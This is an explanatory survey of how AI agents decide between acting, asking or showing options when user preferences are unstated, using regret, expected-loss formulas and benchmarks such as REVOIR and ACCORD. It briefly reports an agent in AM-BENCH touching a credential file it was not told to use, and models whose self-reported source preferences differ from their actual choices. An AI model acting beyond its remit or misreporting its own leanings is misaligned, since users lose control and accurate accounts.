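When the agent can list what the user might want but doesn't know how likely each possibility is, it can use *minimax regret*. Regret is how much worse an option is for the user than the best available option, given what she actually wants. *RIGA* (2023) defines the rule in three steps. The agent first calculates the most the user could lose by getting option x instead of one particular alternative. It then finds the largest such loss over all the alternatives, which is the maximum regret of x. Finally, it picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

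Suppose the agent can choose from three of the earlier itineraries: A through Frankfurt for 240 francs with a 40-minute connection, C through Munich for 290 francs with 70 minutes, and E through Munich for 480 francs with 100 minutes. The traveller has exactly one of three constraints, and the agent doesn't know which. She may care only about getting the lowest fare, refuse to change at Frankfurt, or need at least 90 minutes to change planes. Breaking either the Frankfurt or the 90-minute constraint is as bad for her as losing 300 francs. The table shows her regret in francs.

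| Itinerary | Wants the lowest fare | Refuses Frankfurt | Needs 90 minutes | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 250 | 60 | 250 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 110 | **110** |
| E | 240 | 190 | 0 | 240 |

For example, if she refuses Frankfurt, A effectively costs her 540 francs and C costs 290, so her regret for A is 250 francs. The agent books C because it is never more than 110 francs worse than the best itinerary, even though it isn't the best under two of the three constraints.

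*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) recommends the rule for agents that know only some limits on what the user might want, because it bounds how bad the result can be. The rule doesn't require the traveller to have a view about connection times, or the agent to guess one.

The agent can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking. In *RIGA*, the agent asks questions until the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance here is 100 francs, the agent has to ask something before it books C. It can skip the question about connection times, which she may not be able to answer, and ask about Frankfurt. If she refuses Frankfurt, C's maximum regret is zero. If she accepts it, A becomes the best choice, with a maximum regret of 60 francs. Both figures are below the tolerance, so the agent can stop asking after either answer.

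Ignoring probabilities makes the rule too cautious in some cases. If eight in ten such travellers want only the lowest fare, and the other two constraints each apply to one in ten, the average regret is 31 francs for A and 51 for C, so an agent that knew this should book A. The rule is also very sensitive to which constraints the agent considers. If the agent adds the far-fetched possibility that she refuses Munich, again at a cost of 300 francs, C's maximum regret rises to 350 and the agent books A instead.

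*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) notes that the calculation can be hard when there are many options and possible preferences. A safe choice may also teach the agent very little about the user. After booking C, for example, the agent still doesn't know whether she minds Frankfurt. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a small regret over one set of options doesn't show that the agent has learned the person's preferences, and generally doesn't carry over to another set.

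### Gaps that norms fill

Minimax regret needs a list of possible constraints, but a user who forgets to mention a constraint won't supply that list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains where the agent could look for missing constraints by comparing the instructions people give an AI system with contracts. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can rarely write a complete contract, one that specifies what to do in every situation. People can't foresee everything, and writing down all they can foresee takes too much effort. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that gaps in what people tell an AI system to pursue are also routine and largely unavoidable.

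Contracts leave things out, but they still work because laws and customs fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations *implied terms*. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no implied terms, so it ignores the vase.

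Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can consult the same norms the worker does. They don't propose programming in a fixed list of norms, because the right answer depends on the situation. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe it is sacred.

An agent can rely on norms where most people agree. It doesn't need to ask the traveller whether she wants to land before her meeting. But it can't infer from norms that she dislikes a particular airport, so it still needs her history. Current agents may also miss constraints that follow from norms. In the AM-BENCH task, for example, a careful employee might have left the credential file alone without being told.

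### Defaults for most people and defaults that make people speak

Contract law distinguishes two kinds of default. A *majoritarian default* is what most people would have chosen, so most people can leave it in place. For flights, it might be economy class and a connection of at least an hour. A *penalty default* is deliberately unwelcome. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that it fills a gap in the contract in a way that at least one party dislikes, which gives that party a reason to reveal information.

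An agent could use a penalty default for spending and buy nothing until the user names a limit. It could also refuse to delete files until she says which ones can go. She will find this inconvenient, but it does no lasting harm and leads her to give a clear instruction before the agent does something it can't undo.

A penalty default works only if the user knows about it and has a preference to reveal. If the agent refused to book any flight until the traveller named a minimum connection time, a traveller with no preference might say "half an hour" just to get her ticket. Penalty defaults therefore suit serious matters on which the user has a preference but hasn't stated it, while a majoritarian default is safer when the user hasn't yet formed one.

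CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) argues that defaults most people want should be easy to change. It also describes defaults that protect people from exploitation, including exploitation of their future selves. An agent could apply this by letting the traveller change her usual seat with one word but requiring her to confirm a higher spending limit.

People may not change a default even when doing so is easy. Schwartz and Scott (2020) discuss "sticky defaults" when considering the limits of state-created default rules. A default is sticky when people keep it even though another would suit them better, perhaps because changing it takes effort or because they take it for a recommendation. The traveller's silence about a Munich booking is therefore weak evidence that she wanted to go through Munich.

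Stickiness can also corrupt the agent's records. Suppose the agent books three trips through Munich by default and she accepts them without comment. If the agent counts these as her choices, the earlier formula raises the probability that she refuses Frankfurt from 20% to 90%, although she has never expressed a view. The agent should record default bookings separately from those where she compared the alternatives herself.

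### Tasks without a history

History helps least when the user does something for the first time. An agent can learn little from the traveller's flights about which school she would choose for her child. Some broad habits may carry over, such as leaving plenty of time or paying more for convenience, and *QUMem* made some of its largest gains in applying earlier information to new scenarios. But there is little evidence from real people about how well preferences carry over between different areas of life. *MemoryCD* (2026), a benchmark that tries to fill this gap, notes that earlier benchmarks using real histories lacked cross-domain coverage. Agents can also apply old preferences too widely, as they do with corrections, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that this worsens the user's experience.

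### The model's own leanings

If neither the user nor her history settles a point, the model's own leanings may decide it. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models for preferences between news outlets, academic journals and shops. In one experiment, the models chose between three articles about each of 3,855 events, from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the models chose, so the models were responding to the names as well as the content. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little, and sometimes made the bias stronger.

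Some of these leanings make sense. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons about health papers but only 19% about computer vision. The differences between models are more worrying for an agent that handles purchases. When models chose between Amazon sellers without guidance, some gave more weight to price and others to ratings. A user who switched models could therefore get a different seller even though her preferences hadn't changed.

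Naming what the user cares about works better than asking for neutrality. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4% without guidance. When told to prioritize delivery, it chose the fastest seller 69.3% of the time, up from 53.9%. In both cases, about 30% of purchases still didn't follow the stated priority. The models in this study are mostly small and now dated, but the larger ones tended to have stronger preferences, so newer models may still have this problem.

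An agent with leanings of its own could still serve the user better than the option a shop preselects, which may be the relevant comparison. Amazon's algorithm for choosing a seller heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped, while the models put more weight on price and ratings.

### Profiles that leak through behaviour

A stored profile creates a privacy risk even if nobody outside can read it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, found that outsiders can infer parts of a hidden profile from the agent's ordinary choices, including on three commercial memory services. A travel company that learned how much the traveller will pay to avoid Frankfurt could charge her more. The agent can limit the risk by using only the parts of her profile that the task requires. Minimax regret and majoritarian defaults don't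 need a personal profile, so they reveal less.

### Stating assumptions openly

Defenders of inference can answer several of these objections by having the agent state its assumptions. For the Munich itinerary, it could write: "I avoided Frankfurt because you paid more to do so on three earlier trips. I assumed 70 minutes is enough to change planes." If the Frankfurt inference is wrong, the traveller can say so in a few seconds. Seeing the 70-minute figure may also help her form a preference about how long she wants to change planes. If she reads the message before the agent pays, the message works much like showing her an option.

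This also makes sticky defaults and the model's leanings easier to notice. Khan and colleagues call for tools that let users see and control the preferences that guide an agent. But an agent can't always report its own leanings accurately. When the researchers asked models which sources they preferred, the answers often differed from the models' actual choices. A safer method is to compare the finished booking with the request and list the features the user didn't specify, such as the airline, airport, connection time and number of tickets.

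The full list could be long, and a user who has to read 20 assumptions may read none of them. The agent should leave out assumptions that couldn't change the choice, such as the airline when one company operates every suitable flight. Others, such as the use of two separate tickets, need a short explanation before the user can judge them.

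## A calculation for choosing between the four courses

The best course for the Hamburg traveller depends on several facts, including how likely the agent is to guess wrong, whether she can answer a question, and how much trouble a wrong ticket causes. The agent combines these facts by calculating her average loss under each course, then picks the course with the smallest loss.

Every loss has to be in the same unit. Suppose one unit is as bad for her as losing one franc, so a question is a loss of 4 units if she would pay four francs to avoid it.

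| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance that the agent's best guess breaks an unstated constraint |
| L | Loss if the error stands |
| q | Cost of a question |
| a | Chance that the question reaches the constraint and the user can answer |
| s | Cost of looking at options |
| r | Chance that the user recognizes the problem when she sees the options |
| d | Chance that she notices it after the agent has acted |
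| c | Cost of putting it right |

The last quantity is a cost rather than a yes or no because some actions can be undone only through a long, expensive or disruptive recovery. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) makes this point and therefore defines an action as reversible within a budget k if undoing it costs at most k.

The expected losses are:

| Course | Expected loss |
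|---|---|
| Act, with no correction possible | pL |
| Ask | q + p(1 − a)L |
| Show options | s + p(1 − r)L |
| Act, then correct | p[dc + (1 − d)L] |

Answering a question or choosing from a set of options takes the user effort every time, even when the agent's guess would have been right. Correcting a result takes effort only when the guess was wrong, but the user also suffers the full loss from any error she doesn't notice.

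Asking beats acting and then correcting when

q + p(1 − a)L < p[dc + (1 − d)L]

Moving the second term to the right-hand side gives

q < p[dc + (a − d)L]

The term dc is the average cost of the repairs that asking a question could avoid. The term (a − d)L is the user's chance of answering the question minus her chance of noticing the error later, multiplied by L. It is negative, and so counts against asking, when she is more likely to notice the error than to answer.

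### Worked numbers

The numbers here are illustrative, and no study has measured them. Suppose p = 0.3, L = 100, q = 4, s = 6, r = 0.8 and d = 0.9. Let a be 0.9 for an unsaid preference, such as the traveller's dislike of an airport, and 0.2 for an unformed one, such as her view on connection times.

| Course | Undoing is cheap (c = 10) | Undoing is dear (c = 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Act, with no correction possible | 30 | 30 |
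| Ask about an unsaid preference | 7 | **7** |
| Ask about an unformed preference | 28 | 28 |
| Show options | 12 | **12** |
| Act, then correct | **5.7** | 24.6 |

When undoing is easy, acting first works best for both kinds of preference. More than half of the 5.7 comes from errors she never notices, so the agent could reduce it by making its choices easier to check.

When a wrong result is expensive to undo, the best course depends on the kind of preference. The agent should ask the traveler about the airport, at a cost of 7, and show her itineraries to learn about the connection, at a cost of 12. Asking her about the connection would cost 28, almost as much as buying a ticket that can't be changed.

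With these numbers, asking is better than showing options only if a is above 0.73. An agent that isn't certain which kind of preference it is dealing with should therefore ask only if it is at least 76% sure that the preference is unsaid. If the two kinds are equally likely, asking would cost 17.5 on average, so the agent should show her options.

### How inference changes the result

Inference lowers p, so the agent can combine it with any of the other courses. The next table shows what happens when a result is hard to undo and the agent learns enough from the user's records to guess wrong less often.

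| p | Ask (unsaid) | Ask (unformed) | Show | Act, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | **7** | 28 | **12** | 24.6 |
| 0.10 | **5** | 12 | **8** | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 8 | 7 | **4.1** |

When p is 5%, the agent should act first even though a correction costs 80. Acting first becomes the better choice when p falls below about 5.6% for an unsaid preference, or about 9.7% for an unformed one. The threshold is higher for an unformed preference because showing options costs more than asking a question.

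Inference can also make the remaining errors milder. In the earlier example, three old bookings raised the chance that the traveller refuses Frankfurt from 20% to 90%. The agent's best guess changed from Frankfurt to Munich, and its chance of being wrong fell from 20% to 10%. If the new guess is wrong, she pays a higher fare to avoid an airport she didn't mind, which is better than holding a ticket she won't use. A cautious default, such as the one that minimax regret picks, helps mainly by reducing L.

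An agent that overrates its own inferences may act when it should ask. Suppose it believes that p is 0.05 when p is really 0.3. It acts because it expects to lose 4.1, less than the 7 it would lose by asking about the airport, but the true expected loss from acting is 24.6.

Searching for evidence also takes time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can look for an answer itself before it turns to a busy person. Another search is worthwhile if

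cost of the search < chance that it succeeds × (cost of an answer + cost of waiting for it)

If the combined burden of an answer and the wait is 4, and the burden of checking the traveller's calendar is 0.5, the agent should check whenever it has more than a 12.5% chance of finding what it needs there. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is to ask after a fixed number of failed searches.

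### Corrections after a question, and wrong answers

The formulas for asking and showing assume that any remaining error stands. But a traveller who has answered a question can still correct the booking. To allow for this, let K be the average loss from a wrong booking that she has a chance to correct:

K = dc + (1 − d)L

Asking then costs q + p(1 − a)K. When the action is easy to undo, K is 19, so asking about the airport costs 4.57 and acting first costs 5.7. Acting first is better for the airport only if a correction costs less than about 5, but for the connection time it is still better at c = 10.

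The right figure is probably between 4.57 and 7. Readers in *Is That Clear?* noticed somewhat fewer errors after clarifying questions, so asking such questions seems to make later corrections less likely without ruling them out.

The formulas also favour asking by counting a failed question only as wasted time, when the traveller may invent an answer that spoils a good guess. If this happens with probability f when the guess was right, it adds f(1 − p)L to the expected loss from asking. With this term added to the original formulas, showing options becomes better than asking, even for an unsaid preference, once f is above about 7%. In PersonaCUABench, 9% of the simulated user's answers conflicted with the task, though not every conflict would ruin the result.

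*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes both possibilities in a similar calculation. After something goes wrong, a robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person first. The person's reply may be correct, uninformative or misleading. In the paper's example, a robot that diagnoses 40% of failures correctly should ask, because its expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% accuracy, it should act, because acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. The robot should switch from asking to acting at 59% accuracy when a question costs 3, as in this example, at 82% when it costs 1, and at 24% when it costs 6. If a question costs 10, the robot should never ask.

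### The value of information

Designers used calculations like this long before language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut used the words of a message to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. This gave two probability thresholds, and LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them, and acted above the higher one. Users could set both thresholds. Horvitz also noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should then be surer before it acts.

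*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to agents built on language models. Its agent can stay silent, ask, offer a suggestion or draft that the user may reject, or act. The calculation has separate terms for interrupting the user, questioning her, reversing a mistake and using private information.

These calculations all rest on the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it in a form that works for any number of guesses and actions. Let b(θ) be the weight the agent gives to the guess that the user wants θ, and U(θ, x) the value to her of action x if that guess is right. The best the agent can do without asking is

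V(b) = maxₓ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, x)

If the user gives answer y, the agent's weights become b_y. The value of the question is then

VoI = Σ P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

with the sum taken over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, and stops asking when no question is worth its cost.

In the earlier choice between Frankfurt and Munich, there is a 20% chance that the traveller refuses Frankfurt. Suppose the cheap Frankfurt ticket is worth 100 to her if she accepts the airport and nothing if she refuses it, while the more expensive Munich ticket is worth 70 either way. Without asking, the agent books Frankfurt, for an expected value of 80. If it asks about Frankfurt first, it can book the better ticket in each case, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94. Asking therefore adds 14, so the agent should ask if the burden of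 asking is 4.

Whether the agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as its uncertainty. If both tickets were worth a tenth as much, the question about Frankfurt would be worth only 1.4, and the agent should no longer ask it, even though it would be just as unsure as before.

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents guessed an animal, diagnosed an illness, predicted which flight a user would choose, or shopped from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The researchers compared the method with others, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. Without any tuning, the value-of-information method matched or beat the other methods in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers used the best settings they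 found for those methods in each condition.

It did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's average reward on the animal and medical tasks, after subtracting that penalty.

| Cost of each question | Value of information | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asked nothing) |

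When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better to ask nothing. It probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The calculation is only as accurate as the model's estimates, which Dong and colleagues found less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

### REVOIR

*REVOIR*, a method from September 2026, also accounts for the chance that the user will correct the agent without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* bases REVOIR on the theory of assistance games. As *AssistanceZero* (2025) explains, an assistance game has two players, a user and an assistant, who act in the same environment and share a reward. The assistant starts out unsure what earns the reward. Because the reward is shared, the assistant has a reason to learn what the user wants, and to stop asking when its questions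 burden her more than they help.

At each turn, REVOIR goes through four steps:

1. **Beliefs.** A language model lists things the user might want and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. **Value of acting.** The agent prepares an action and works out its average score across these possibilities, minus any cost. If the user can make corrections, the agent also simulates them and adds the expected value of trying again.
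3. **Value of asking.** The model proposes several questions and simulates the user's answers. For each answer, the agent updates its weights and calculates the value of acting.
4. **Decision.** The agent asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it acts.

In simplified form, the two values are

V_act = E[score now] + E[score after a correction − cost of the correction]

V_ask = E[V_act after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer

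where E is the average over what the user might want and say. When the agent's action is final, the second part of V_act disappears. Because V_ask includes the V_act that follows the answer, REVOIR allows for corrections after a question, which the simple formulas leave out.

### Results on ambiguous questions

The researchers first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and another language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. Messages carried no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rose with length.

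The agent's answer was final in one version of the test, while the user could correct it in the other. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. With REVOIR and the information-gain method, the agent counted no penalty for its own messages of up to 300 words or for user messages of up to 150. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to reason before each step.

| Method | Final answer: questions | Score | Corrections allowed: questions | Corrections | Score |
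|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.18 | 0.550 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.569 |
| Information gain | 8.18 | 0.529 | 7.77 | 1.48 | 0.556 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |

Once users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.18 to 3.63. With a tighter limit of 100 words for the agent and 50 for the user, the number of questions again fell by about half, but the total rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

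REVOIR's main advantage is that it saves the user effort. ReAct's answers were almost as good when corrections were possible. When answers were final, an agent that generated 20 ReAct replies at each step and chose among them scored 0.564, higher than REVOIR at any word limit, though it used over three times as much text.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately often beat every method that asked questions, because the model covered several meanings in one reply and the scoring didn't penalize the extra material. For instance, it named the actors from five productions of the Santa story. Giving several answers works for a written reply but not for booking a flight, since an agent can't sensibly book every itinerary.

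### Results on household tasks

The second test used a benchmark from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025). An agent prepares breakfast in a simulated home for one of 16 simulated people. They have about 14 preferences each on average, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and about five or six of these preferences apply to a typical task. The agent can ask questions, and a program checks which preferences the finished breakfast satisfies. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 70B for people whose preferences the agents had not seen.

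| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asked | 28.6% | 0 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asked | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knew every preference from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

Without examples, REVOIR did about as well as the agent that always asked, while asking a tenth as many questions. This depended on tracking each possible preference separately. A version that tracked whole sets of preferences satisfied 33.0% of preferences, less than ReAct's 36.8%.

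Even the agent that knew every preference failed to satisfy a third of them. Part of p is therefore the chance that the agent knows what the user wants and still does the wrong thing, and asking the user questions can't reduce that part.

### Limits of REVOIR

REVOIR considers only the value of the next question, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the traveller could save money with two separate tickets, but only if she has no suitcase and accepts the risk of a missed connection. Learning either fact alone might not change the booking, so REVOIR could give both questions a value of zero and ask neither, even if she would take the cheaper trip. In the breakfast test, the penalty for each question was so small that a question was worth asking if it raised the expected share of satisfied preferences by 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about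 two questions, which may have been too soon.

The experiments also relied on simulated users. To check the simulated user in the question-answering test, the researchers had people read its conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. These readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 where it had rejected an answer. Six of those ten disagreements concerned answers that looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the simulated user was supposed to mean. Real users might miss such errors, which would make d lower than in the experiment.

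Corrections also took unusually little effort, because the user only had to read a wrong answer and write a short reply. The breakfast test didn't allow corrections. REVOIR therefore shows that an agent can adapt when corrections are easy, but nobody has tested it on purchases or deletions that are hard to reverse.

REVOIR's most important limit for unformed preferences is that it assumes the user's intent exists before the conversation starts. Assistance games usually make this assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human knows the objective and the robot doesn't. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human sees her own preference, while the assistant has to learn from her actions and the rewards that follow.

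### Users who are still learning what they want

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round of their game, a person suggests one of several options, and a robot decides which one to take. The person then finds out how good the robot's choice was. The robot sees her suggestions but never the results.

If the person already knows roughly what she wants, the robot can copy whatever she suggests most often. But if she is still learning, this rule can keep them both from discovering a better option. She tries one option, finds it acceptable and suggests it again, so the robot keeps choosing it.

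A robot can avoid the trap by sometimes choosing an option the person didn't suggest, and doing so less often over time. Chan and colleagues prove that this leads to the best option in the long run if the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far. In the good strategies they computed, the robot typically explored on the person's behalf, watched what she suggested, and then settled on the best option.

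A traveller who has only ever had 40-minute connections may likewise not know that she would prefer 70. An agent could book her a longer one to find out, but each experiment would be a real trip. Showing her two itineraries is easier if she can judge them by looking. *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper*, a later review of the work, describes the game as probably the simplest one in which a person is still learning about her rewards. Even so, it shows a benefit that the expected-loss formulas leave out, which is that an option or a correction can teach the user something that helps her on later trips.

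### Whether people weigh uncertainty and cost this way

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make a similar calculation when deciding whether to ask. In the first experiment, 125 participants read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, name only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the length of the menu and how easy it was to guess the customer's taste.

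When the menu was long, participants asked more often if the customer's taste was hard to guess. This uncertainty made no clear difference with a short menu, because participants could just list everything.

The researchers explain this by *expected regret*, the amount the bartender expects to lose by acting now instead of with full information. It is the most any question could be worth. In their fitted model, a perfect answer has a value of 1, and listing everything carries a penalty of 0.32 for a long menu and 0.11 for a short one. Those estimates imply an expected regret of 0.32 for a long menu when the customer's taste is hard to guess, and 0.17 when it is easy. For a short menu, it is 0.11 either way. A version of the model without the penalty for listing everything fitted the answers significantly worse.

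In the second experiment, 118 participants rated how likely they were to ask or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" There were one, two or three cabinets. Mistakes ranged from trivial ones, such as opening the wrong cabinet, to serious ones, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

Participants' ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was any uncertainty, but hardly changed when the uncertainty increased further. The ratings also rose when mistakes were serious, but only by an estimated 4.5 points or so. People therefore moved in the direction the calculation recommends, but by much less than the difference in stakes would suggest. They seem to ask whenever the risk passes some threshold.

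These participants imagined themselves in the agent's position, so the results don't show how many questions they would tolerate from an agent. Tsvilodub and colleagues also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask. They note that there is no obvious common scale for comparing a tediously long answer with a broken door, although the calculation requires one.

### The disputed quantities

In the worked example where corrections are expensive, the agent should ask about the airport. That choice depends on three quantities on which there is little agreement.

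- **Whether users can answer.** If a falls from 0.9 to below 0.73, the agent should show options instead.
- **What questions cost.** If q rises from 4 to above 9, showing options is again better. Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question, but the tenth may annoy a user more than the first, and they acknowledge that measuring this burden is an open problem.
- **What errors cost.** If c falls from 80 to below about 15, the agent should act first, and the result also depends on L and on how often users notice errors. The cost may change while the agent works, since later steps can build on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that earlier theories predict that the timing of a question should matter, but did not measure how much.

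## Whether questions can reach a preference that is not yet formed

In the worked example with serious mistakes, an agent should show options instead of asking once the chance of a usable answer falls below 0.73. Supporters of asking and supporters of showing disagree about whether that chance is above or below 0.73 for real users. Supporters of asking assume that the user already has an answer, so if the agent doesn't get it, the question was bad. Supporters of showing reply that the user hasn't yet formed some of the preferences that matter to her, and that a better question would only get a more confident guess.

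Two benchmarks from 2026 test agents on simulated users who can't answer some questions, and agents did badly on both. But the researchers wrote the rules that decide which questions these users can answer. The results are therefore much better evidence of how agents treat such users than of how many real users are like them.

### Preferences that appear when the agent mentions them

*ACCORD* (2026) sorts the preferences users leave out into four kinds. Its opening example is a person asking an agent to book a flight to New York.

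| Kind | Example | When the simulated user reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | Travel dates | When the agent asks |
| Soft underspecification | Few layovers | When the agent asks, but she admits she is flexible only if the agent has trouble |
| Unachievable | A budget below every fare | When the agent asks, with a fallback once she hears that nothing fits |
| Triggered | Checked luggage | Only when the agent mentions it |

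Hard underspecification corresponds to an unsaid preference, and a triggered preference is meant to be an unformed one. The traveller in the example doesn't realize that she needs to check a bag until the agent shows her a fare that includes one.

The benchmark has 100 shopping scenarios, set in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products, and 100 travel scenarios, each with two to four bookings. Shopping scenarios average 4.9 preferences, of which 0.35 are triggered, and travel scenarios average 11.3, of which 1.75 are triggered. For shopping, the triggered preferences come from unusual product options, such as a tub of protein powder with exactly 19 servings. For travel, a language model wrote them so that the best option met them and its three closest rivals didn't.

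GPT-5.1 played the user. She deflects if the agent asks what size of tub she wants, but if it mentions a tub with 19 servings, she says she wants that one.

The table shows the average score for two of the four kinds, in tasks the agent completed. A score of 1 means the result always satisfied the preference.

| Agent | Shopping: hard | Shopping: triggered | Travel: hard | Travel: triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
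| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

In shopping, triggered preferences were by far the hardest kind for every agent. In travel, unachievable preferences were about as hard as triggered ones, or harder, for four of the five agents. Every agent satisfied all the preferences in fewer than 30% of the scenarios.

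The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent declare, before each step, whether it was unsure about any of the user's preferences. If it was unsure, it had to write to the user; otherwise, it had to act. Across both prompts, shopping scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 for hard preferences and from 0.09 to 0.30 for triggered ones. The 0.30 came from GPT-5.1, which had scored 0.18 without the new prompt, but the shopping set contains only about 35 triggered preferences, so the improvement amounts to roughly four of them. The new prompt barely changed Claude's results. Llama and DeepSeek asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns, and DeepSeek's completion rate in travel fell from 100% to 57%.

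The prompt's small effect is unsurprising, because an agent can report doubt only about features it has thought of. An agent that hasn't thought of luggage will report no doubts and book the flight.

### How much of the gap comes from asking

Some of the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 probably reflects how often an agent meets a preference by luck, rather than what it can learn by asking. DeepSeek sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed with the ordinary prompt, yet it scored 0.71 on hard preferences. Many products presumably meet a common requirement, such as a budget limit, whether or not the agent asks about it, but few meet a requirement for 19 servings.

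In travel, an agent can satisfy triggered preferences by luck too. One option satisfies everything the user wants, so an agent that finds it by asking about the airline and the price satisfies the triggered preferences without raising them. Claude's 0.65 therefore doesn't mean that it brought out 65% of them.

The simulated user, GPT-5.1, also made mistakes. In the researchers' own checks, it failed to reveal a triggered preference in 22% of the shopping cases and 25% of the travel cases where it should have. These failures would lower even a perfect agent's score.

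A more important limit is that the rule still lets some questions work. According to *ACCORD*, direct questions can't elicit triggered preferences, but its simulated user reveals one whenever the agent names the exact value. "Do you have any other requirements?" fails, but "Do you need to check a bag?" should work. *ACCORD* therefore compares open questions with specific ones as much as it compares asking with showing. In CoPref, which is stricter, no question unlocks a preference that needs an example.

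Under *ACCORD*'s rule, the agent can ask the Hamburg traveller whether 40 minutes is too short, but under CoPref's it has to show her the itinerary. The sweater study behind CoPref doesn't show which rule is right, because it began with questions such as which neckline people preferred and never asked "Would you like a V-neck?"

### CoShop

CoShop is the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on CoPref. It has 300 simulated users, who shop for clothes, films or books. Each is modelled on a real customer, and her hidden target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. A task has four stages:

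1. The agent talks to the user for up to five turns. It can ask 20 questions and show her ten items.
2. It searches the catalogue, which has between 27,000 and 39,000 items, without her.
3. It writes a report that recommends five items.
4. She picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then.

The agent succeeds if the user picks the target. It can fail by leaving the target out of the report, or by including it when the user can't tell it from the other four.

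Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 94.3% of cases when it received all of the user's preferences at the start, but in only 27.6% when it had to learn them through conversation. This shows that search wasn't the problem, but the gap reflects every difficulty of talking to a user in five turns. GPT-5.2's results isolate the effect of unformed preferences better. It succeeded in 57.0% of cases with users who could answer a question about any feature, and in 27.7% with CoPref users, who needed examples or explanations for some features.

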